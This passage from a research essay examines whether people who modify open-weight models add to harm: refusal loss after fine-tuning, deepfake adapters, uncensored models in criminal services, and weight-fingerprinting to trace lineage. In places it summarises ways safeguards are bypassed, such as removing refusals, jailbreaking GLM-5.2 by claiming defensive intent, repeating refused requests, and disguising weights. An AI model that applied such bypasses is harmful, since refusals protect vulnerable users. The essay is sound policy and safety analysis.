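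SafeLoRA, another precaution, compares a developer's raw model with its assistant version to estimate which changes to the weights made the model safe. It then adjusts the parts of a new adapter that depart too far from those changes. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that it cut the share of harmful answers from 6.9 to 3.2 per cent in a Llama 3.1 8B model trained on mathematics, while lowering accuracy by less than one percentage point. In a Qwen3 8B model trained on science questions, the most accurate SafeLoRA version gave more harmful answers than ordinary LoRA and was slightly less accurate.

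Han and Takahashi's patch applies the idea behind abliteration in reverse. They find the pattern of internal activity that separates harmful from harmless requests in the original assistant, then strengthen it in the derivative's weights. Finding the pattern for a small model takes one or two minutes on a single graphics card, and the same patch works across derivatives of one base. The patch raised the Llama group's average safety score by 8.5 points, more than the group had lost. It also made the Qwen group safer, but it increased refusals of harmless requests and reduced general ability more than it did in the Llama group.

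The clinic could also put a filter in front of its model. In tests by Li and colleagues, Meta's small Llama Guard filter blocked 98.6 per cent of the dangerous medical questions, but also 7.4 per cent of ordinary clinical ones. A doctor might soon switch off a filter that blocked one in fourteen ordinary questions.

None of these methods works reliably for every model, so modifiers still need to test a model's safety before and after fine-tuning. Many of them use the same fine-tuning programs, whose makers could add a few dozen examples of refusals to the training data by default and run the test automatically. Upstream developers could supply such examples with their weights. These steps would reduce a risk that criminal investigations and laboratories' pre-release tests would miss.

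### When a weaker refusal matters

A lower refusal rate is not itself a harm. Perhaps nobody will ever ask the clinic's model how to make a weapon, and anyone who wants that information can download one of the thousands of models whose makers deliberately removed the refusals. Accidental losses therefore probably add little to the risk of deliberate misuse.

The objection is weaker for people who never went looking for an unsafe model. A patient in despair who asks the clinic's chatbot about a fatal dose uses the model the clinic provides, and the availability of models stripped of safeguards elsewhere doesn't change its answer. Suppose the chatbot receives 10,000 questions a year and should refuse ten of them. If it fails at the rates in Paramkusham's test, fine-tuning raises the expected number of failures from 0.15 to 1.18 a year, which would mean about a thousand extra failures a year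 across a thousand such clinics. The traffic figures are invented, and the test used general rather than medical requests. Failing to refuse doesn't always produce a dangerous answer, and a staff member who reads the conversation may be able to step in.

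## Whether modified models add to harm

The argument for a third category also requires that people who modify models add to the risk. Counting the models stripped of safeguards on a hub can't show whether they do, because a model adds nothing if nobody uses it to do harm, or if everyone who does would have done just as much harm without it.

### A world without modifiers

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) sets out six steps for assessing marginal risk. An analyst names a threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources, then works out how serious it already is without open-weight models and what protects people from it. Next, the analyst looks for evidence that open-weight models make the threat worse, considers how easily defences could adapt, and states the assumptions behind the answer. The paper checked seven studies of misuse against these steps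 and found six incomplete. The conclusions of those six might still be right, but the studies on their own had not established that open-weight models increased the danger.

The right comparison for judging modifiers is a world in which Alibaba, Meta and Z.AI still publish their models but nobody else publishes derivatives or the tools for making them. The framework allows hypothetical comparisons like this one, as well as the more obvious comparison with a world that has no open-weight models. Without published derivatives and tools, people could still alter a model on their own computers, but they would have to do it without Heretic, ready-made adapters or somebody else's compressed copy. Harm that would still happen under those conditions belongs to the existing categories, and only the rest counts towards a third.

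A rough formula makes the comparison explicit:

added harm = N × (1 − s) × h

The harm a community adds can be estimated by counting the people who do harm with its models, subtracting those who would have done the same harm anyway, and multiplying by the average harm each person does. If, to use invented numbers, 1,000 fraudsters use models stripped of their safeguards and 95 per cent of them would have run the same scams by other means, the community is responsible for the harm done by 50 of them. If only 40 per cent would have, it is responsible for the harm done by 600. This method somewhat understates the total because it leaves out people whose substitute would have been slower or less convincing. Most of the published evidence is about how many people do harm with these models, while most of the disagreement is about what share of them would have done it anyway.

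### Sexual images of real people

Fake sexual images of real people are probably the best-documented harm from modified models. People were making them with Photoshop before these models existed, and one bot on the messaging service Telegram used earlier techniques to produce more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* still found a clear marginal risk. Somebody who knows how to fine-tune an open-weight image model can make a version that depicts a particular person, and once that version is public, people with no skill can use it.

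In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted such versions on Civitai, a model hub that specialises in image generators. They found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity", with about 14.9 million downloads between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Four-fifths were LoRA adapters, which a maker could train from as few as 20 photographs in about 15 minutes on a high-end home graphics card. Of the 100 most downloaded models, 97 depicted women and one a man. Some models depicted little-known people, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

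An adapter that reproduces someone's face can have innocent uses. Only 14.5 per cent of these models were tagged "sexy", and 0.2 per cent were tagged "nude". But Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to omit such tags. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons, and nobody knows how many images other people made or what those images showed.

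Civitai also let people offer money for a model or a picture, and these offers are some evidence of what users wanted. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) examined 4,847 of them from October 2023 to January 2025. About 62 per cent asked for a LoRA adapter, and 48 per cent involved sexual or other adult material, for which the average payment was $6. In total, 323 requests asked for a real person's likeness, and 289 of those were for a woman's. Only 24 of the 323 were openly explicit, so open commissions for sexual deepfakes were rare, but a customer who asked for an innocuous adapter could still use it to make them.

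There are many other ways to make such images. Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026), in *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, tested 155 face-swapping phone apps and found that 70 per cent allowed a clothed person's face to be put on a naked body. None of the apps advertised this. Around the turn of 2026, users of the social network X discovered that Grok, a hosted model, would undress women in photographs. By one estimate, it did so 6,700 times an hour at the peak.

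Some image models on Hugging Face also comply with requests to undress people without any trick. For AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), investigators gave nine leading image-editing models an AI-generated picture of a person and asked, in one plain sentence, for the clothes to be removed from the upper body. Seven did so. The investigators also monitored requests to image-editing applications on the site and found that 73 per cent were sexual, and that most of those sought to undress or otherwise sexualise somebody. The published summary doesn't separate modified models from original releases, so the seven models that complied could be evidence against modifiers, upstream developers or both.

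A teenager who wants to humiliate a classmate therefore doesn't need a community-made adapter, so s may well be high for this kind of abuse. Daffalla and colleagues cite a count of publicly reported incidents at 90 schools since 2023, involving more than 600 students, but the count doesn't show which tools the culprits used.

Adapters of particular people aren't interchangeable. One more stripped chatbot may add very little harm, but an adapter that depicts a woman nobody has depicted before exposes a new victim. It can also place her in any scene, as often as the user likes, whereas a face swap needs an existing picture of a body. Training an adapter is easy, but few users seem to do it. The "Celebrity" models came from 2,804 accounts, one of which uploaded 975 of the models, and there were about 5,300 downloads per uploader. Many of those downloads are presumably by the same people, but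 the ratio still suggests that most users depend on someone else to make the adapter.

The premise therefore holds for this harm, and it suggests a remedy that existing measures leave out, which is to target the models tailored to this abuse. The base image models run on an ordinary laptop, and *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* argues that stopping their spread is infeasible but that a crackdown on the tailored models is feasible and warranted. Such a crackdown would probably be incomplete. After Civitai banned models of real people, users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

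### Traces of criminal use

Evidence about text models with their safeguards removed is less direct. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for models without safeguards on Hugging Face and then for the services that ran on them. Because many model cards leave out how the model was made, the researchers linked 17,104 models to the models they were built from and the data they were trained on. They labelled some of these models by hand and trained a program to infer the rest from their connections. One model's card, for instance, did not mention safeguards but named a dataset of toxic answers used to fine-tune the model. The program classed 11,598 models as uncensored, and was right about 99 per cent of the time on models whose status the researchers already knew.

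This total includes more than stripped models. About three-quarters are compressed copies, and some of the rest are base models that never had refusal training. The most downloaded, with almost 20 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, unchanged from the French company Mistral's release. The list also includes GPT-J, a base model from 2021. Both base models would exist even if nobody modified models. The criminal chatbot WormGPT reportedly ran on GPT-J, so its seller had no refusals to remove.

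The researchers then identified 52 websites that used these models. Thirty-seven offered sexual role-play and ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. Lin and colleagues class sexual role-play as a malicious service, which is an odd label for fiction between an adult and a chatbot, although such role-play can become harmful. Muah.AI, a role-play site with more than 14,000 active users, ran on two models from the Dolphin series, which it renamed. It reportedly hosted prompts describing child sexual abuse, although its rules forbid them and it has begun to remove them. Seventy-one per cent of the sites also offered ordinary or closed models, such as GPT-4o. Some operators could presumably have continued with only those models, though probably not for requests that ordinary models refuse.

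Criminals discuss these models too. A search of three underground forums found 32 relevant listings that mentioned 61 models in total. Most of the listings advertised applications. In others, experienced users explained how to build a private substitute for a commercial criminal chatbot, and one gave a script and the names of four suitable models. A beginner who followed that guide would depend on modifiers at every step. The listings are evidence of interest and supply, but they include no count of victims or of scams that would otherwise have failed.

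Some people also leave their own models open to strangers. Ollama, a program for running models, normally accepts requests only from the computer it is on, but changing one setting opens it to the internet. For SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, researchers at two security companies scanned for such machines over 293 days and found 175,108 in 130 countries. More than a third appeared in the scans only once. An attacker who finds one can use it to write spam while its owner pays for the electricity, and no company is watching for abuse.

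According to a Reuters report reprinted by Carrier Management (2026), the researchers could read the system prompt, the standing instructions on how a model should behave, for roughly a quarter of the models they observed. They judged that 7.5 per cent of those prompts could enable harmful activity. The figure is widely reported as a share of the models, but the prompts in question came from only about 2 per cent of those observed, and nobody knows whether the hidden prompts are similar. Anyone can also give a system prompt to an unaltered model, so the standard "uncensored" instructions that SentinelLABS found on at least 201 machines, or roughly one in 900, are not evidence that somebody had changed the weights.

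Modifiers probably contribute more to this problem by compressing models than by removing refusals. In the survey, 72 per cent of the quantized models used 4 bits per weight, and 48 per cent of the machines had a model in one particular 4-bit format. Without redistributors, some of these owners would have had to compress a model themselves or wait for its developer to do it. But the great majority of people who use these copies do so for ordinary reasons, and the owner who exposed a machine is best placed to fix it.

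### Base models that refuse little

Removing refusals matters only if the original model had some. Two government bodies tested the abilities and refusals of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in mid-2026, when it was probably the most capable open-weight model. One was the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI found that the model was about as good at computer hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier, but well behind the best models. In one test, models had to build working attacks using known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. GLM-5.2 achieved 21.4 per cent of the possible results, compared with 57.2 per cent for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

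GLM-5.2's refusals depended on how testers described the job. It never refused on ten tasks from the Chrome test, but it refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even after testers added public jailbreaks. A copy with its refusals removed would therefore offer little extra to someone who can state a hacking problem in technical terms, but more to someone who says the aim is sabotage. This is an inference, because CAISI did not test such a copy, and removing the refusals from such a large model might damage it.

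GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models but less often than the other Chinese ones. It still refused some questions, so someone could modify it to refuse fewer. The test measured whether the models complied and how detailed their answers were, but not whether the answers were correct.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had even less trouble with safeguards, reporting in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that they hardly interfered with its testing. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times. Someone who removed DeepSeek V4-Pro's safeguards for hackers would mostly spare them from having to repeat requests.

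AISI also measured the gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as models released four months before it. On a simulated 32-step attack against a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it matched a model almost seven months older. The simulation had no defenders trying to stop the attack. The short tasks are the stronger evidence because there are more of them. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

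This gap gives defenders time to repair their systems with the help of a closed model while its developer watches for abuse. It ends when somebody publishes weights of similar ability. Modifiers can shorten it only by as long as the new model's refusals would have delayed people, which seems to be close to zero for most hacking tasks. Almost all of the change in hacking risk therefore comes from the upstream developer's decision to publish, which supports the objection that the release is the real cause, at least for cyberattacks. The same is probably true of GLM-5.3, because it was trained to find flaws.

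The exception would be a modifier who makes a model better at attacks. Lin and colleagues collected 413 models whose makers advertised them for offensive security, and some companies have published whole series of such models. If this training works, it adds a danger that was absent from the model the upstream developer released. But the researchers tested whether models refused and how harmful their answers looked, not whether the models could break into computer systems.

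### Skilled and unskilled users

Skilled criminals can strip models themselves, for example by repeating the simpler attacks from the Waterloo-led tests, but they might not need to. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, a security consultant describes Russian-language forums where hackers discuss how easy it is to jailbreak GLM-5.2. Sometimes they only had to tell the model that they wanted to protect their own company from attack. For such people, s is close to 1, and a ready-made stripped copy saves them perhaps an afternoon's work.

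Someone without those skills gains more from a stripped model. Lin and colleagues provide the best measurement of how much, because they tested a sample of modified models alongside the parent models. Editing the weights to suppress refusals raised the share of harmful requests that a model answered from 12.5 to 68 per cent, and fine-tuning on unsuitable data raised it from 20.6 to 77.6 per cent. If nobody modified models, a beginner would not have Heretic either, and would have to learn some programming, find a jailbreak that works or settle for an older base model that never refused.

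How much this matters depends on what the beginner wants to do. Fraud is the easiest task to do without a modified model. A scam email can look like an ordinary message about an unpaid invoice, and an unmodified model is unlikely to refuse to write one if the user doesn't mention the scam. Spam filters can also catch the message whoever wrote it. A fraudster who runs a modified model at home has no account for a company to close, but the same is true of an unmodified one. The community probably helps each fraudster only a little, but there are a great many fraudsters, and nobody has measured the total effect.

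Hacking takes more skill, which for now limits what a beginner can do with a model that never refuses. The consultant who described the forums also told Axios that much of the AI-written malware in circulation isn't very good, and that criminals' skill has not caught up with their wish to use AI on a large scale. Someone who can't tell whether an attack program works gains little from a model that will write a bad one. The user's skill will probably matter less as models carry out more of an attack unaided. GLM-5.2 stalled around step 11 of the 32 in AISI's simulated network. If a later open-weight model can finish, the user will need only to state the goal. Refusal of openly malicious goals would then be one of the few remaining obstacles, so stripping it from a model would matter more for hacking than it does today.

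Very few people would try to make biological weapons, but the possible harm is enormous, so an average is nearly useless. In early 2024, two studies found that language models gave would-be attackers no significant advantage over the internet, but the models have improved greatly since. A trained biologist wouldn't need a ready-made modified model, because they could remove a model's safeguards themselves or phrase questions as research. A complete novice who had one would still have to do difficult laboratory work. A ready-made copy could make the difference for someone with some scientific training, little interest in computers and a strong wish for privacy. Such people must be very rare, which makes the added risk hard to estimate but doesn't justify treating it as zero.

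### Defenders and researchers

Some people use models that don't refuse requests to prevent harm, and a fair estimate of the harm these models add has to subtract the harm they prevent. The security company Graphistry called GLM-5.2 the first open-weight model it would recommend for work close to the frontier. Defenders can run such a model on their own machines without sending confidential data to anyone, and its developer can't withdraw it. AISI also estimated that GLM-5.2 was cheaper than Opus 4.6 on tasks that both models always solved, at $6.12 per task compared with $15.17.

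But the original model has these advantages too, because they come from publishing the weights. If GLM-5.2 never refuses to develop an attack in a technical setting, neither a hired tester nor a thief needs a stripped copy. The case for stripping is stronger where the original does refuse. When CAISI measured what American models could do, it ran them without the safeguards around them so that refusals would not hide their abilities. A small security firm can't expect to get that kind of access.

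Refusals also hinder research on abuse. Ghosh and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to sort the requests on Civitai by theme, but OpenAI's models refused to process prompts containing extremely explicit pictures. For requests that the site had rated as adult, the researchers could therefore submit only the titles and descriptions, and they may have missed deepfakes as a result. They also had privacy concerns about sending pictures of real people to a company, and suggested that later studies consider models that run locally. A local model with fewer refusals could help with both problems.

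Protective uses are harder to find for an adapter that reproduces one actress. Researchers might train a detector on its output, but they could instead make a few adapters of consenting people. The balance of benefit and harm is therefore worst for sexual deepfakes, where the evidence of added harm is also strongest. In security work, banning every model that answers questions about hacking would considerably hinder defenders and stop few professional attackers.

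### The absence of a catastrophe

No catastrophe has been traced to a model stripped of its refusals. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) wrote in *Beyond the Binary* that nobody had yet witnessed widespread catastrophic misuse of any open-weight model, and warned against mistaking this for evidence of safety. That warning is slightly too strong. People have been able to download models without refusals for years, and if the early ones had made mass murder easy, somebody would probably have tried by now. The lack of catastrophes is therefore some evidence about the safety of those early models, but much weaker evidence about GLM-5.3, which has been public for only a few months, and about later models.

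The record is also more informative about large harms than small ones. If an attack killed hundreds of people, investigators would examine it in detail, including the attacker's computer. A pensioner who loses £2,000 to a convincing letter may not report it, and the police have little reason to ask which model wrote the letter. The lack of traced frauds is therefore almost no evidence of how many frauds occur.

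Better evidence would have to come from criminal cases. When the police seize a computer with a model on it, they could record which model it is and who, if anyone, altered it. Enough of these records would give a direct estimate of how many criminals rely on models that other people modified. The file's name might not identify the model, because anyone can change it, so investigators would need to use the weights to work out which models it was derived from.

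## Tracing which model a derivative came from

A model's lineage is the record or reconstruction of which models went into it. The police need it to learn who altered a model found on a fraudster's computer. IBM would need it to warn everyone whose model descends from a flawed release of Granite 3.1. A clinic might want it to find out whether its medical chatbot ever had refusal training.

A model's lineage can be declared, inferred or attested. Uploaders declare it when they name a parent model on the model's page. Other people infer it from the model's weights or its answers. Attested lineage comes from signed records that software makes during training, which anyone can check afterwards. Most known lineage of open-weight models comes from declarations.

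### Missing and false declarations

Hugging Face gives uploaders a field for the parent model, but the field is optional and nobody checks what they enter. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites research that found no documented parent for more than 60 per cent of models on Hugging Face. The company has asked volunteers to fill in some of the missing entries by hand.

Ordinary software has fewer such gaps because installers fetch the packages that a program lists as dependencies, and a missing entry soon causes an error. A fine-tuned model, however, contains all its own weights, so it runs just as well with the parent field empty.

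Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, studied 317,133 language models on Hugging Face and found that more than half of the fields for the licence and the method of derivation were empty. But models in the most common format come with a configuration file, which programs need to load them, and its settings tend to change when somebody fine-tunes or quantizes the model. The researchers trained a program to predict the missing fields from these settings and the tags on the model's page. With the gaps filled, they could follow the methods used in 131,788 chains of descent, up from 31,795. The program identified a model's general type correctly 97.7 per cent of the time, but the new entries are still guesses, and a guessed licence doesn't give anyone permission to use a model.

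Some declarations are false. In June 2024, outside investigators showed that the Llama3-V project was largely a copy of MiniCPM, a Chinese model. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also considers the reverse, where someone seeks credit by claiming that a successful model descends from their own. Most empty fields are probably empty because the uploader didn't bother to fill them in.

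### Comparing weights

Fine-tuning starts from the parent model's weights and usually changes them only slightly, so an investigator can recognise a parent and its derivative by comparing their weights. Models that started from different random weights lack this similarity, even if they were trained on the same text.

A common measure is cosine similarity. It treats each model's weights as one long list of numbers, a or b:

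cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies matching entries and adds the results. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the two lists, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A value of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. Suppose a parent's weights have a length of 100 and fine-tuning moves them by 5, at right angles to the original weights. The cosine between the parent and the fine-tuned model is then 100 / √(100² + 5²), or 0.9988. For unrelated models, the positive and negative products mostly cancel, so the result is close to 0.

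Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, makes this comparison without downloading whole models. It reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a model of about 15 gigabytes, always from the same positions so that the samples are comparable. In one check, a 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

A fine-tune can be even closer to its parent than that quantized copy was. The tool correctly identified Llama 2 as the parent of Nous-Hermes, but the fine-tune scored so high, at 0.9998, that the tool classified it as a quantized copy. This error matters for safety because a quantized copy should behave much like the original, while a light fine-tune may no longer refuse harmful requests.

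The tool combines the cosine with other signals, such as how the spread of the weights changes from layer to layer, and compares each model with 37 base models. It reports a match only if the estimated probability of descent is at least 90 per cent, and treats anything from 50 to 90 per cent as inconclusive. In a test on 13 models with well-documented parents, it chose the right parent from eight candidates every time, and it made no false matches in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. The test was small, however, and a tool that wrongly matched 2.7 per cent of unrelated pairs would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of making no mistakes in 107 independent comparisons.

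Heavier training weakens the signal. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) compared Llama 2 with ten public models of the same shape, using a score that filters out the structure such models have in common. Two chat models descended from Llama 2 scored above 0.99. CodeLlama, which had long further training on code, scored only 0.336. It was still easy to recognise as a descendant, because the seven unrelated models all scored below 0.001.

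Changes to a model's architecture, such as its number of layers, also make tracing harder. SOLAR-10.7B has 48 layers, made by joining the first 24 layers of Mistral-7B to the last 24. modelDNA found no match between the two models because Mistral-7B has 32 layers. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, compared the models one layer at a time and identified exactly which Mistral-7B layer each SOLAR-10.7B layer came from.

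### Parents, children and merges

Cosine similarity between two models is the same in either order, so it can't show which is the parent. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) solves this by adding a third model from the same family, which it calls a witness.

Suppose different people fine-tune a parent model, P, for unrelated tasks, producing two children, A and B. The changes from P to A and from P to B go in unrelated directions, so the cosine between them is about 0. The changes from A to P and from A to B are partly aligned, because both go back towards P. If A and B are equally far from P and the three models form a triangle with a right angle at P, the cosine is 0 at P and about 0.71 at A and B. To tell which model in a pair is the parent, the test calculates the cosine at each and picks the model with the lower value. In the real models, the average cosine was 0.023 at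 the parent and 0.553 at the child.

On 176 language models from 16 families, the test correctly identified the parent 95.3 per cent of the time with one witness, compared with 74 to 77 per cent for older methods. Averaging over every available witness raised this to 99.4 per cent. The results were checked against uploaders' declarations on Hugging Face, so some of the apparent errors could be mistakes in those declarations. The test also requires a pair already known to be parent and child. Distinguishing parent-child pairs from siblings was harder, with a balanced accuracy of 82.4 per cent.

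The geometry also shows when the method fails. Let ρ be the cosine between the child's change and the witness's, both measured from the parent, and let λ be the size of the child's change divided by the size of the witness's. The test chooses correctly only if

ρ < λ / 2

It therefore goes wrong when the child has changed far less than the witness, or when both have changed in much the same way. The second case could easily happen with stripped models, since many people run the same program on the same base model. An investigator would do better to choose a witness with an unrelated purpose, such as translation.

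A merge has more than one parent. A simple merge averages its parents' weights, so samples of the weights are enough to work out the proportions. In a toy model with two weights, suppose the shared base model is (10, 10), one fine-tune is (11, 10) and another is (10, 12). A merge at (10.7, 10.6) differs from the base by (0.7, 0.6), while the fine-tunes differ from it by (1, 0) and (0, 2). The merge is therefore 70 per cent the first fine-tune and 30 per cent the second.

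With real models the fit is only approximate, and modelDNA looks for the shares that leave the smallest error in

y − x₀ ≈ Σ βᵢ (xᵢ − x₀)

where y is the merge, x₀ the base, xᵢ each suspected parent and βᵢ that parent's share. The base makes up whatever is left of the total. Subtracting the base is essential because fine-tunes of one model usually have cosines above 0.99 with each other, which makes their contributions almost impossible to separate. The changes that set them apart are much more distinct.

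Bin Adil and Aamir tested this method on three models. The maker of Monarch-7B had published its parents' shares as 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the tool estimated them as 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. It still classified the result as ambiguous, partly because two of the parents had changed in nearly the same way. The method also depends on which candidate parents are listed. When the list for another model included its grandparents but left out its true parent, the tool gave one grandparent a share of 44 per cent.

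### Working from a model's answers

When a company offers a model only through a website, investigators can't inspect the weights and have to work from the model's output. Sometimes a piece of unusual knowledge is enough to identify the original model. Zhang and Goldstein mention that the investigators of Llama3-V used rare inscriptions from ancient Chinese oracle bones as questions, with the modern characters as answers.

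A more systematic test gives two models the same prompts and counts how often they predict the same next word. If they agree much more often than unrelated models do, they probably share an ancestor. Li and colleagues ran such a test, designed by Ivica Nikolic and colleagues, on their own collection of models. The test found 146 of 160 related pairs and wrongly matched one of 2,400 unrelated pairs. But as Zhang and Goldstein point out, separately trained models can give nearly identical answers to open-ended prompts. Similar behaviour is therefore weaker evidence of descent than similar weights.

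Ogawa and colleagues rebuilt whole family trees using a little more information, namely the probability that each model assigns to a given piece of text. Fine-tuning on mathematics problems raises the probability that a model assigns to their solutions, and the model's descendants inherit some of that rise. Suppose model A has learned mathematics, and model B has learned mathematics and then translation. From A to B, only translation improves. From the original base model to B, both improve. The most likely parent is therefore the model from which exactly one task improves and nothing else changes much. Each possible parent gets the score

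s = largest rise − max(second-largest rise, largest fall)

and a standard algorithm then finds the tree with the highest total.

The researchers tested this on 25 trees of seven or nine models. With the original training examples, the method identified the right parent 74 per cent of the time. With new examples of the same tasks, accuracy fell to 56 per cent, still far better than guessing, which would be right about one time in six for the smaller trees. They also assumed that the root and the tasks were known, that no model was missing and that nobody had merged any models, none of which is true of a real hub. The task is much easier with access to the weights. Simply comparing them revealed every link in the same trees, but not which model was the parent.

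| Source | Question | Size of test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin Adil and Aamir | Which base model does this come from? (weights) | 13 models, 107 unrelated pairs | No errors |
| Thakur and Khoury | Do these share an ancestor? (weights) | 3 related and 7 unrelated public models | No errors |
| Li and colleagues | Which of the two is the parent? (weights) | 176 models in 16 families | 95.3% correct |
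| Li and colleagues | Are these related? (answers) | 160 related and 2,400 unrelated pairs | 146 found, 1 false match |
| Ogawa and colleagues | What is the whole tree? (probabilities) | 25 trees of 7 or 9 models | 74% of parents correct, or 56% without the training examples |

### The Pangu dispute

In July 2025 a group called HonestAGI accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) set out the evidence in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*. They measured how widely the weights vary in four parts of each layer, which gives four curves running from the first layer to the last. They calculated how closely the curves of two models rise and fall together. Pangu and Qwen averaged 0.927, where 1 is a perfect match.

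Huawei's research division, Noah's Ark Lab, denied the accusation the next day, saying that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The Decoder reported that the analysis later disappeared from GitHub. In its post, HonestAGI had also cited a notice in Huawei's published code that named Alibaba's Qwen team as the copyright holder, according to zhangxinyue (2025). The notice suggests that some of the code came from Alibaba, but engineers can reuse the code that runs a model without reusing its weights.

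Interpreting the score of 0.927 requires knowing the background distribution, which is the spread of scores between unrelated models. On this measure, those scores are far from zero. Among twelve models that Yoon and colleagues compared, most pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7, and pairs within the Qwen family scored between 0.4 and 0.9. The accusation therefore rests on the gap between 0.927 and the top of those ranges, which is much smaller than the gap between 0.998 and 0.003 in modelDNA's check. Twelve models make only 66 pairs, which is enough to show that a score is unusual, but not that it would be rare among thousands of pairs.

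Later tests of the same measure gave mixed results. Zhang and Goldstein found that it detected 99.2 per cent of related pairs at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. But their benchmark contained no models made by enlarging a smaller one, which is what HonestAGI said Huawei had done. Yoon and colleagues did check one model that Alibaba had openly made this way, and its curves stayed close to its parent's. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) tested the measure on more than 110 pairs, including pairs of different-sized models from the same series. The measure separated those pairs poorly from pairs with no common origin, often giving both the same scores.

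The Pangu score is a good reason for suspicion but is not conclusive, and Zhang and Goldstein still list the model's origin as unclear. Yoon and colleagues went much further, writing that the model's core contributors were probably aware of misconduct, although comparing weights cannot show what anyone knew.

### False matches across a whole hub

The rate of false matches matters even more in a search of millions of models. Hugging Face hosted 2.9 million models in July 2026. If almost all of them were unrelated to a given base model, a test that wrongly matches 1 per cent of unrelated models would produce about 29,000 false matches.

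This matters more for smaller families. The tree of Granite 3.1 contained 146 derivatives, so even if the test found all of them, only about one match in 200 would be genuine. Qwen has more than 170,000 derivatives, so about 86 per cent of its matches would be genuine with the same test. Both families would probably have fewer false matches than these figures imply, since many models on the hub generate images or recognise speech and have weights that can't be compared with a language model's.

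Checking one unknown model against many possible parents causes a similar problem. With 37 base models and a 1 per cent error rate for each comparison, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.99³⁷, or about 31 per cent, if the errors are independent.

A stricter threshold reduces false matches but can miss more true ones. The weakest of the five methods that Zhang and Goldstein compared found only 37 per cent of related pairs at a 1 per cent error rate, while their own method found all of them. Their method calculates the probability that two unrelated sets of weights would line up so well by chance. For related models, this probability is usually so small that the choice of threshold hardly matters. With a threshold of one in ten billion, a search of the entire hub should produce no false matches by chance. The calculation assumes that the weights of unrelated models line up at random,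 which is reasonable if the models began from different random numbers. Two models that began from the same random numbers count as related even if neither descends from the other.

Bin Adil and Aamir regard a false accusation as the worst mistake a tracing tool can make, so they accept more missed matches to avoid it. This trade-off is sensible for public accusations. A hub that only wants to send uploaders a safety notice could accept more false matches, because an unnecessary notice does little harm.

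### What fingerprints miss

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, leaves no trace of the teacher in the student's weights, because the student has its own starting weights and only learns to imitate. In Thakur and Khoury's tests, distilled students scored about 0.002 against their teachers, while unrelated models scored about 0.003. If somebody fine-tuned Llama on answers written by a stripped model, comparing weights would lead back to Llama and miss the source of the bad behaviour.

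People can also deliberately disguise a model's weights without changing how it behaves. Thakur and Khoury's score withstood the disguises they tried, but several simpler comparisons did not. Bin Adil and Aamir don't claim to catch someone who is prepared to retrain a model on a large scale, and they note that attackers have defeated fingerprints researchers had believed were robust.

Most people who modify a model have no reason to disguise its origin, unlike a firm that has broken a licence. People who strip refusals tend to advertise the fact, and a volunteer who leaves the parent field blank is not hiding anything. Fingerprints are therefore most reliable for tracing models from the well-meaning and careless people who would make up a third category of risk, and least reliable for tracing those from determined wrongdoers.

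### Signed records

Signed records would remove much of the guesswork. A program can reduce a file to a short code, called a hash, that changes if anyone alters even one weight. Fine-tuning software could record the hashes of the parent model, the training data and the finished model, and the modifier could sign this record with a private digital key. Anyone who downloaded the model could recompute its hash and check the signature. If every modifier did this, the records would form a chain back to the upstream developer.

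The software has to make these records during training. A hash can't link a model to an altered derivative afterwards, because any alteration changes the hash. Thakur and Khoury also point out that models already in circulation lack the detailed training records that some verification schemes require.

A signature proves who made a statement and that nobody has changed the file since, but a modifier could still sign a record that names the wrong parent. To rule this out, a trusted party would have to observe the training or repeat part of it. Comparing the weights would take less work and would catch anyone who named an unrelated model.

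An AI bill of materials extends the idea to everything that went into a model, including its datasets and licences. Software companies already keep such lists to check that their products are safe and legal. Ajibode and colleagues argue that the AI version will remain theoretical until somebody can reliably recover the missing information, and they suggest that hubs could fill in entries automatically when people upload models. The makers of fine-tuning programs could do even better by having them produce a signed record by default, since a program can identify the model it loaded. Users of open-source programs could switch this off, but people who leave the parent field blank out of laziness probably wouldn't bother.

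### What lineage could do for safety

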